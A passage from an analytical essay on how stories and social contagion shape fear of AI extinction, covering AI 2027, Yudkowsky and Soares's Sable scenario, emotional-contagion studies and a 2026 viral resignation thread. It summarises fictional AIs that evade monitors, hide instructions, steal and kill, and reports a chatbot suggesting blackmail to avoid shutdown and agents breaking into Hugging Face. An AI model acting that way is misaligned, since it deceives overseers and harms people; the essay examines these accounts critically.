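Kokotajlo's team included so much detail partly because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", while acknowledging that this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. Writing out every step led them to notice questions they had missed. The detail also let people check later who had been right, and the team offered prizes for the best competing scenarios. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a less ambitious scenario in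 2021, in which he got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

Detail is valuable because it makes a warning possible to disprove, but it also makes the warning more persuasive. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the AI 2027 team's material "in an engaging style", and the team jokes that he is responsible for the fun parts. Exact figures also make invented events look like records of real ones. In the scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 are running at about 50 times the speed of human thought in September 2027. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo about it to the New York Times, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

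The date in the title has also caused confusion. In November 2025 the team explained in an added note that 2027 had been its most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across the board, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. The two can differ a lot. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less would call it the most likely year, but would still see an 80% chance that AGI would arrive in another year or never.

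The forecast also becomes less certain as it goes on. The team based the events of 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and says that the pace of what follows could be up to about five times slower or faster. But the later chapters are written as definitely as the early ones, and the extinction comes in the most speculative part. If the early chapters come true, that shows something about the team's skill at extending trends, but much less about whether a superhuman machine would kill people.

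The story also includes sceptics. In late 2027 the public dismisses warnings because earlier ones came to nothing, and by 2028 people who worry about AI safety are "the butt of jokes". People could plausibly react this way if a cunning machine were deceiving them. But it also means that doubtful readers see their own doubts expressed by characters who are about to die, and that a year without a disaster is just as consistent with the story as a disaster would be.

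The team also wrote a second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control. That should reduce any feeling that doom is inevitable. But the two endings don't have equal standing, because the team wrote the extinction ending first, based on what seemed most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way for things to go better from the same starting point.

### Sable and the parables

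In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander summarises a story about Sable, a new AI belonging to a company called Galvanic. While working on hard maths problems, Sable finds a way of thinking that its monitors don't recognise, and decides to escape. It hides instructions in the version that the company releases to the public, steals cryptocurrency and recruits people who believe it is their boyfriend. It then spreads a virus that feels like a mild cold and, a month later, gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Humanity, desperate for cures, gives Sable enormous computing power, and it eventually becomes intelligent enough to do without people.

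In the online supplement *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their story "isn't a prediction" and that stories "can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot". In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose the setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They consider their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because a true account of the future would be full of odd details that nobody would believe.

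No other AI in the story is as clever as Sable. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* explains that this is partly because the authors expect a large gap between the first superintelligence and its rivals, and partly because one such AI is easier to write about. They also made Sable's rise slow enough for readers to follow, though *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says it could have reached superintelligence almost at once. The ending, by contrast, is their best guess at what is physically possible. A reader can't easily tell from the story which details are forecasts and which are there for convenience.

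Some details of the story are replaceable. The video channel AI in Context retold it in a 40-minute video and published a list of its changes. The makers cut several plot points to save time and replaced some of Sable's abilities to make it more like current AI systems.

Alexander, who is worried about AI himself, thinks the plot harms the book. He saw the technique that suddenly makes Sable cleverer as an unjustified assumption that happens to favour the authors' view, and he thought each new twist gave readers another chance to find the whole thing crazy. He prefers the "boring" plot of *AI 2027*, which he helped to write. His reaction qualifies the conjunction fallacy. Details make a story more convincing when they explain the outcome, as an invasion explains a diplomatic break, but readers who notice them as coincidences find the story less convincing.

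The book's parables work differently from its scenario. In one, gods play a game in which each sponsors a kind of living thing, and the god of the first humans announces that it is about to win. The others are baffled, because humans have no claws, armour or poison, and the redwood-god cannot see how a human body could produce rocket fuel. Readers know that humans reached the Moon, so they side with the human-god and feel that underestimating intelligence is foolish. But whoever writes a parable decides who turns out to be right. Someone could also write one about a god who boasts every million years that its clever new animal is about to take over, and is always wrong.

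Another series of stories is about Mink, an AI that a company trains to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, Mink cages people and forces them to chat happily forever. In later versions, it prefers artificial chat partners, then meaningless strings of text, and finally angry partners. Yudkowsky and Soares use these complications to argue that training an AI for one thing can make it want something quite different. Unlike the plot twists in Sable, the stories show a range of outcomes, and the reader doesn't have to believe any particular one. They illustrate this mismatch between training and desire, but give no evidence of how often real training produces it.

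### The case against arguing by story

Steven Pinker made a broader objection in a 2023 dialogue that Tyler Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. Pinker said that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another", so that their ignorance multiplies with each link in the chain. This is correct if every link is necessary. But Pinker doesn't list the links in that passage, so a reader can't tell how many there are or how weak they are.

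Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, examined Yudkowsky and Soares's book more closely. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and write partly in their own defence, since critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They found that the chapter on why AIs would turn out hostile contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research". They also complained that the theory fits any behaviour. They pointed out that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office could be kind or could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second idea seriously without specific evidence.

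The charge about testing is strong, because a story can't count as evidence for the theory it illustrates. A commenter on the forum where the review reappeared partly answered it by arguing that some of the dangers would only show up in very capable systems, so a lack of examples among weaker ones proves little. That argument is a reason not to feel reassured, but it is not evidence of danger. Since the review came out, incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 have given both sides more real behaviour to argue about.

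The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took the risk of human extinction very seriously, was early to warn that stories can distort people's judgments about it. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, he described a "good-story bias". People get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, so they should suspect themselves of overestimating how likely a scenario is if it would make a good film. Bostrom's example was that humanity suddenly dying out without warning may be much more probable than heroes repelling an invasion of robot warriors, even though the invasion would be more fun to watch.

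Critics can cite this bias against both *AI 2027* and Sable, which include leaks, schemes and last-minute decisions. But correcting for it doesn't necessarily make people less worried. Bostrom thought the correction would shift probability from exciting disasters to dull ones, and might raise the total probability of disaster. In the same paper, he put the chance of an existential disaster at at least 25%.

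In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) compare extinction threats to endangered species. Conservationists find that the public cares about Siberian tigers but ignores the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Agar and Vilaça think extinction threats compete in the same way for a limited supply of worry, and that Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, attracts more of it than climate change does. They distinguish worrying more because of new evidence, such as what ChatGPT turned out to be able to do, from worrying more because of a film, which provides no evidence.

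The distinction is helpful, but it does not show that people worry too much about AI. Agar and Vilaça say they do not estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can say how much worry is appropriate. They also accept that a film can push worry towards the right level. *The Day After Tomorrow* showed a sudden ice age that climate scientists do not take seriously, but it drew attention to a real problem.

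### One chain or many routes

Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply to such criticism is that their story describes one of many ways to reach the same outcome. Almost anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. They write that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing, but that they had no room for them. Others have written such stories. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published on the blog of AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, starts instead with a race between four AI developers.

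Simple arithmetic can support either side. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though every step is likely. If there are four separate routes to a catastrophe, each with only a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 34%.

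Tversky and Kahneman noticed that people tend to overestimate the chance that several likely steps will all happen, as when a plan goes smoothly, and underestimate the chance of an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of that plan. This could lead readers to find the Sable story too convincing, and engineers to trust their own safety plans too much.

The 33% figure depends on two conditions. First, each 80% must be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the first four steps would make the fifth almost certain, the fifth should be assigned a probability nearer 100%. Second, every step must be necessary. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's AIs, a memo leaks and the committee votes 6–4, but a 7–3 vote would have led to the same ending. Including such details in the multiplication gives the probability of that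 exact story, which is bound to be tiny and isn't useful to know. A review in Lawfare names three questions that are harder to avoid: how difficult it is to make an AI's goals match human ones, whether an AI with the wrong goals could actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives.

Splitting any event into enough steps can make it look improbable. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. By early 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%. A candidate who has passed four unlikely stages is probably stronger than people thought, and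 Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had not allowed for this.

Caution about high probabilities makes people underestimate events that need many steps. If an event needs ten steps and the true chance of each is 97%, the event has about a 74% chance. Someone who gives each step only 90%, because going higher sounds arrogant, will estimate about 35%.

Breaking a problem into stages is still a reasonable method. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones. Before anyone called the method a fallacy, he wanted to see more examples of people using it and whether it had helped them. In a related discussion, a participant in a large forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters used it all the time. The method also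 doesn't necessarily lead to a negligible estimate of the danger. Alexander considers the objection about chains of assumptions reasonable, but finds it hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare within a decade.

Counting routes can also be misused to make catastrophe seem too likely. Twenty independent routes at 10% each would give an 88% chance of catastrophe, so someone can make it look nearly certain by listing more routes and slightly overestimating the probability of each. The calculation also assumes that the routes are independent. The chance that at least one of the original four routes happens is only 10% if they would all happen together or not at all, and 40% if no two could happen together.

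Most routes to an AI catastrophe need a machine that is both hostile and powerful enough to win, so the routes are not independent. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone builds such a machine, and that if someone does, each of the four routes has a 40% chance, independently of the others. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is about 22%, compared with 34% if the routes were fully independent. Adding a hundred more routes of this kind could not raise it above 25%. To justify a higher figure, someone would have to show that such a machine is more likely to be built, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this case must rest on the arguments in the first part of their book, not on the story of Sable.

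## Whether fear of AI is contagious

A frightening story about AI only affects public opinion if it spreads. Meredith Whittaker said that ghost stories are contagious, and Marc Andreessen called moral panics a social contagion. "Contagious" can mean at least four things here.

Suppose a woman reads an article about AI and human extinction and comes home frightened. Her husband may grow tense because she is tense, before he knows what is wrong. He may also reason that she doesn't scare easily, so there is probably something to worry about. He then forwards the article to six friends, although he didn't forward last week's article about AI and tax returns. The article reached his wife partly because an editor had noticed that alarming headlines get more readers.

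Emotional contagion means catching a feeling from another person's expression of it, as when a husband becomes tense because his wife looks alarmed. If he takes her alarm as a sign of danger, he is learning something rather than catching a feeling, and he may be right. Forwarding an article or choosing its headline is not contagion either, because it affects which messages people see, whatever anyone feels. A critic who shows that one of these happens with AI has not shown that the others do.

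### Catching a feeling

Emotional contagion in the strict sense is automatic. People copy one another's faces, voices and postures without meaning to, and their feelings converge. In practice this is hard to separate from "social appraisal", in which someone uses another person's reaction to judge an event. According to *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns*, a person who sees a frightened face tends both to copy the expression and to see whatever is happening as frightening.

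*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the best-known test outside the laboratory, a one-week experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in January 2012. For one group of users, Facebook's software hid some of their friends' posts that contained at least one positive word. For another group, it hid some that contained negative words. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

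People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words in every 10,000. People who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words and six more positive words in every 10,000. The largest of these differences was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, far too small to notice in any one person. Kramer's team argued that small effects matter on a network of Facebook's size, where they would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

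Counting words is a crude way to measure feelings. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact, without feeling any worse. The negative words covered sadness and anger as well as fear. The most important finding for the argument about AI is that negative posts were no more contagious than positive ones. If good and bad moods spread at about the same rate, emotional contagion alone gives fear no advantage over enthusiasm.

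The experiment is also notorious because Facebook did not ask users for permission. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that the company may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. This objection concerns how the researchers got the result and does not dispute the result itself.

In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used the weather to study whether emotions spread between Facebook users, without altering anyone's feed. Rain changed the emotional tone of users' status messages and those of their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. Rain in one city gives people in another little reason to feel worse, so the friends were probably responding to the mood rather than to any information.

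Moods do seem to spread online, at least a little. But neither study was about AI, and with AI the mood usually comes with a claim. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay on X about AI taking over office work. In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, the writer Haley Nahman recalled reading it in bed, "my chest tightening as I went". She may have caught Shumer's alarm, but she had also just read that her profession might be about to disappear, which would frighten most people even in a calmly written essay.

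### Retelling a danger

Many people hear about a hazard from someone who heard about it from someone else. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, recreated this with about 150 people in 15 chains. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six news articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers analysed up to ten people per chain.

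Most facts were lost or distorted as people passed them on. In one chain, the first conversation included 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. Warnings lasted longer than reassurances. Curves fitted to the conversations imply that the tenth person made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only about 11% as many positive ones.

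People also tended to leave out the parts of the message that conflicted with their own view of triclosan's danger, whether reassurances or warnings, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then shifted their views a little under halfway towards the tone of what they had heard.

These findings are closer to learning from someone else's alarm than to emotional contagion. They don't show contagion in the strict sense, because Moussaïd's team asked people how dangerous they thought triclosan was, not how afraid they felt. The participants knew almost nothing about triclosan beforehand, so it was reasonable for them to give weight to somebody who had at least heard about it. The problem is that they picked up the speaker's attitude much more accurately than the facts behind it.

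Warnings may also have lasted longer partly because the participants were already inclined to worry. They had no opinion of triclosan, so the researchers asked them instead how dangerous they considered chemicals in food and cosmetics. The average answer was about 0.65 on a scale from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous).

Computer simulations of the same process support this reading. A balanced message grew more alarming as it was passed on if the simulated people began worried, and more reassuring if they began unworried. In a group with no initial leaning, chance alone could push it to either extreme. If this is roughly how people talk about AI, a forum of worried people will make the news sound worse with each retelling, and an office of enthusiastic engineers will make it sound better. Critics who use contagion to explain pessimism about AI need to say why it doesn't also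 explain optimism.

Risk researchers call the wider process the social amplification of risk, an idea that Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. Information about a hazard passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, reporters, officials and neighbours. Each one passes on only part of what it received and adds its own emphasis. As a result, the public may end up far more or far less worried than the experts. For example, people tend to worry little about the dangers of poor diet, too little exercise and too much sun, even though officials keep warning about them.

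The kind of hazard seems to matter too. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had 154 people pass written messages along 14 chains. Half of the chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people dread, and half with food additives, which they dread less. The first person in each chain read four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Of the positive and negative statements that people then wrote, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food additive chains. The negative share rose reliably along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains.

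Extinction caused by AI has nearly every quality that makes people dread a hazard, so this result suggests that the idea would spread easily when people retell it. But the evidence is limited. The study had only seven chains for each topic, and a direct test did not find that negativity grew faster for nuclear energy than for food additives. People have also heard stories about Chernobyl for decades, which may have affected how they retold information about nuclear energy. Jagiello and Hills suggested repeating the study with invented hazards.

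They also tested whether accurate information would calm people. At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches, and in one of them the sixth person read the original balanced documents along with the latest message. That person distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the other branch, but the messages about nuclear energy were not reliably less negative. With so few chains, the study could easily have missed a modest calming effect. Still, the result suggests that correcting Yuval Noah Harari's story about GPT-4 and the captcha might make retellings more accurate without making them much less negative. People who knew more about the topic beforehand changed their opinions less.

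### What people click on and share

The news site Upworthy, known for its viral headlines, routinely showed different visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines shown more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

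Because the headlines in each experiment led to the same story, the difference can't come from bad events being more important. But it is small. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared. Other features of the wording could matter much more. In one experiment, a headline with the negative word "crushed" had a click rate of 1.10%, while another with the negative word "troubling" had a rate of 0.66%. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", so the 2.3% figure measures negativity in general rather than fear.

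People also share negative news more, at least from some newspapers. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post, along with hundreds of millions of posts. After adjustment for other features of the articles, negative ones got an estimated 1.91 times as many shares. The effect was much larger on Facebook (98% more posts) than on Twitter (34%). The study did not assign headlines at random, so some of the difference may come from negative articles covering more important events.

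Other researchers have found the opposite. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman showed in 2012 that positive New York Times articles were more likely to make the paper's most-emailed list. They also found that articles that provoked strong reactions, such as awe, anger or anxiety, did well, while sad ones did badly. Watson and colleagues note that a study of Dutch news also found that positive articles had the advantage on Facebook and Twitter, while a study of Facebook posts from American and British news outlets found no effect of tone.

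Berger and Milkman's result fits AI quite well. A prediction that AI will cure cancer can inspire awe, and a prediction that it will kill everyone can cause anxiety, so both should spread more widely than a sober article about the accuracy of software for sorting insurance claims. If so, people who get their news from social media will hear too much about both extremes, and it's unclear which they will hear about more.

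### How a small advantage grows

A slight preference for sharing frightening items can make them much more common than neutral ones if it applies at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a frightening item leads to 1.05 further shares on average, and each copy of a neutral one leads to 0.95. After 20 steps, 100 copies of the frightening item would become about 265 (100 × 1.05²⁰), and 100 copies of the neutral item would become about 36 (100 × 0.95²⁰). The frightening item would then be about seven times as common.

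The result depends heavily on the assumptions. After 10 steps instead of 20, the ratio is less than three. If the frightening item had an advantage of only 2.3% at each step, the size of Upworthy's effect for one negative word, it would be about 1.6 times as common after 20 steps. (Clicks aren't shares, so this is just a way to get a sense of scale.)

The calculation also doesn't show whether the frightening item is true. An accurate warning about a contaminated water supply would spread in the same way. Because alarming posts are shared more, the number of them somebody sees is a poor guide to how much there is to be alarmed about.

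### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The obvious way to apply this research to AI would be to count how many news stories and posts about AI mention extinction each month. No such count seems to be available for 2025 and 2026. The published figures come mostly from opinion polls and the view counts of individual posts.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, wrote by far the most successful of those posts. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then, for a few months at most, at Anthropic. In a seven-post thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that senior people tone this down for the press but express fear in private.

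Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had passed 150 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the figures at 169 million views and 164,000 reposts on 13 September.

Other insiders had issued similar warnings to much smaller audiences. The table combines Forlini's figure with those in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and, for Shumer's essay, *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026).

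| Post on X | Date | Subject | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | Neglect of safety | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | A world "in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Matt Shumer's essay | February 2026 | Loss of office jobs | Over 55 million in 24 hours |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction | Over 150 million in two days |

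These figures are rough. One person can account for several views, which Lichtenberg overlooks at one point by treating 100 million views as 100 million accounts. A view also doesn't mean that someone read the post, let alone believed it.

Coxon's thread stood out partly because of who replied. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo.

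Amodei disagreed with Coxon about what to do. Coxon had suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. In an essay published the day before the CNN interview, Amodei called for pacing AI development but said this did not mean halting training.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while the Pentagon rejected the warning. Some coverage, such as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, was openly mocking. Albergotti (2026) argued in Semafor's *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe such warnings will miss real risks, including economic upheaval.

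All four kinds of contagion probably played a part. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), who thinks the industry profits from such panic, describes receiving many messages from anxious followers after sharing a sceptical reply to Coxon on Instagram. The messages don't show how common the fear was, since calm followers had no reason to write. They also don't show that the followers caught a feeling from Coxon, since reading that they might be dead by 2030 could have frightened them by itself.

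The press also helped the thread spread. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo, which it may well be. Even so, journalists had decided in advance that the thread was news, so it didn't begin as one man's post that strangers happened to pass along.

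The thread contained very little evidence about how dangerous AI is. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents, no specific incidents and no proposals that the public could act on. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, pointed out that Coxon had not revealed any private information about either company's practices.

But the thread also made a claim about what people inside the companies believe, and the replies were good evidence about that, since Hubinger knows his own opinion better than anyone else does. His reply is much weaker evidence that the opinion is right. He, Marks and Benton all worked for the same company and presumably saw much of the same research and talked to one another about it, so their agreement doesn't provide three independent reasons to accept the opinion.

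### Three kinds of cascade

Commentators have used three theories of how opinions snowball to explain the thread's success. Lichtenberg mentions the "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People hear a claim repeatedly, find it more plausible because it comes to mind more easily (the availability heuristic), and repeat it to others. In Kuran and Sunstein's theory, a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

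In an "information cascade", people copy others because they assume that others know something. Suppose two strangers, one after the other, choose the left-hand of two restaurants. A third person slightly prefers the one on the right but reasonably concludes that the first two probably had their reasons, and joins them. A fourth sees three people on the left and does the same. The restaurant fills up, although only the first one or two choices reflected anyone's own information. The crowd is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, even though every diner behaved sensibly.

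paddo reports that Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade instead. Here nobody changes their mind. People who already hold a view keep quiet until they see others say it safely, and then they speak up as well. If Mowshowitz is right, the replies from Anthropic's researchers were not a case of fear spreading through the company. The fear was already there, and Coxon made it easier to admit.

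The three theories make different predictions. A preference cascade requires people to have already held the opinion, and some evidence suggests that much of the public did. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, eleven months before the thread, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Coxon therefore can't have created this majority, although he may have made people more confident in their opinion or more willing to talk about it.

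An availability or information cascade should increase the number of believers. To detect that, somebody would have to ask the same people the same question before and after the thread. The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 asked how concerned people were, not how likely they thought extinction was, so comparing its 73% with the 53% would misleadingly suggest a large rise.

### Paying people to spread the warning

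Some of the alarm about AI spreads because organisations pay to promote it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how groups worried about extinction began to sponsor videos by people who already had large audiences. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

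The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of what they made in that time to deal with AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. Some sponsored videos outside the fellowship did not mention extinction.

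Paid distribution is almost the opposite of contagion, because a message that spread by itself would not need a sponsor. ControlAI's 8,000 views suggest that warnings of extinction often don't spread by themselves. The audience for the sponsored videos came mostly from the creators' existing popularity, and a company advertising an unrelated product on the same channels could have reached the same people.

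Sponsored creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, the SciShow star who made a paid episode with ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the range of views seriously. Opponents of the worried side also have money. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were campaigning against people they called "doomers".

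Creators try to make frightening material spread. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views.

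This looks like a more dramatic version of Upworthy's headline tests, but Spartz had no control group. YouTube might have recommended the video more widely that week for other reasons, and nobody would remember the story if the new title had failed too. It is still a good example of media selection. Anthropic's researchers had reported both details, and the more frightening one reached millions of people because a creator was looking for whatever would draw them in. Spartz later moved towards stories of AI takeover, which he said evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

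### Why extinction faded and came back

In May 2023 the extinction statement made headlines around the world. Leike's resignation a year later got a small fraction of the attention that Coxon's would later get. Governments held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023 but called its successor in Paris in February 2025 an "AI Action Summit". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships.

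Worry about AI did not fade along with attention to it. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped in 2023 and then stayed at about half. A thrilling story may fade once everyone has heard it, as an epidemic fades when it runs out of people to infect. But most of these Americans apparently had not stopped worrying; they had stopped hearing much about extinction, or had heard about it and found other things more pressing.

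The return is difficult to explain by contagion alone. If warnings of extinction spread because fear is exciting, Sharma's should have done well on X in February 2026. Users were evidently willing to share alarming posts about AI, since Shumer's essay about office jobs reached 55 million views there that month, but Sharma's warning reached only about a million.

Several things had changed by September. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, giving people a real example of AI systems acting outside human control. Forlini and her editor thought this was one reason the thread spread so far. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. These events bear on how dangerous AI is, so someone who became more worried after the break-in was responding to evidence, whether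 or not they weighed it correctly.

Lichtenberg emphasises a different change, the growing hostility to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Opposition became a majority view in the United States in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity bills, and other polls found that at least 71% opposed having a data centre built in their area. Lichtenberg argues that when Hinton left Google in 2023 and gave his warning, there was no such resentment to help him persuade people.

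If that is right, the thread's success is weaker evidence that the public has finally understood the risk than some people think. A high electricity bill is a good reason to oppose a data centre, but it isn't evidence that AI will kill anyone. Anger about one problem can make people readier to believe in another. If that happened here, new events would explain why public attention changed but wouldn't justify the change in belief.

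A defender of the contagion theory can also point out that cascades depend partly on luck. Two nearly identical posts can do very differently because a famous account happened to share one of them in its first hour. On this view, luck alone explains why Coxon's post took off and Sharma's didn't. That could be true, but the theory then fits every outcome, including one in which Sharma's post took off and Coxon's didn't.

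The most plausible account is that events made people more receptive to the message, which then spread by contagion. An infection keeps spreading only if each case leads, on average, to more than one other, which depends on how susceptible people are as well as on the germ. The message hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, but its audience had since seen the break-in, the fights over data centres and, within hours of the thread, Anthropic's own researchers agreeing with it. Those events could have raised the average number of further shares each share led to from just below one to just above it, enough for the message to keep spreading. This would explain why the reaction was so much larger than that week's events seemed to warrant.

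Researchers could adapt the rainfall study to test this. They would need an event, such as a local dispute over a data centre, that makes people in one place more worried about AI but gives their friends elsewhere no information about its dangers. If the distant friends also became more afraid of extinction, contagion would be the likely cause. If they didn't, and fear rose everywhere at once after incidents like the one at Hugging Face, the critics would have to concede that people were mostly reacting to the news.

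## Whether AI fear repeats earlier panics

People can overreact to real news, and many critics think the public has done so before. They argue that people have often expected technology to end civilisation and have been wrong every time, so those who expect it from AI are probably wrong too. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this argument in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, where he calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". He recalls that a magazine announced an age of famine in 1964, and that writers in the early 1970s thought the planet, which now has eight billion people, could not sustain four billion.

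Some of the fears on Lewis's list were at least partly justified. He includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill "tens of millions", and says that Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. By those figures, the forecaster overestimated the deaths but was right to worry about a pandemic. Lewis also accepts that global nuclear war, another fear on the list, posed a real existential threat.

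*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues more cautiously that there would be precedent if at least some concerns about AI faded. People at first worried about what portable cameras, and later drones, would do to privacy, but then got used to them.

### The five marks of a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a study of Britain's alarm over mods and rockers, two youth groups involved in disturbances at seaside towns. He called the villains of such episodes "folk devils". Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists the five features by which Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later identified a moral panic:

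- Concern: some conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat those responsible as folk devils.
- Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate the conduct or the threat it poses.
- Volatility: the panic erupts suddenly and can disappear just as fast.

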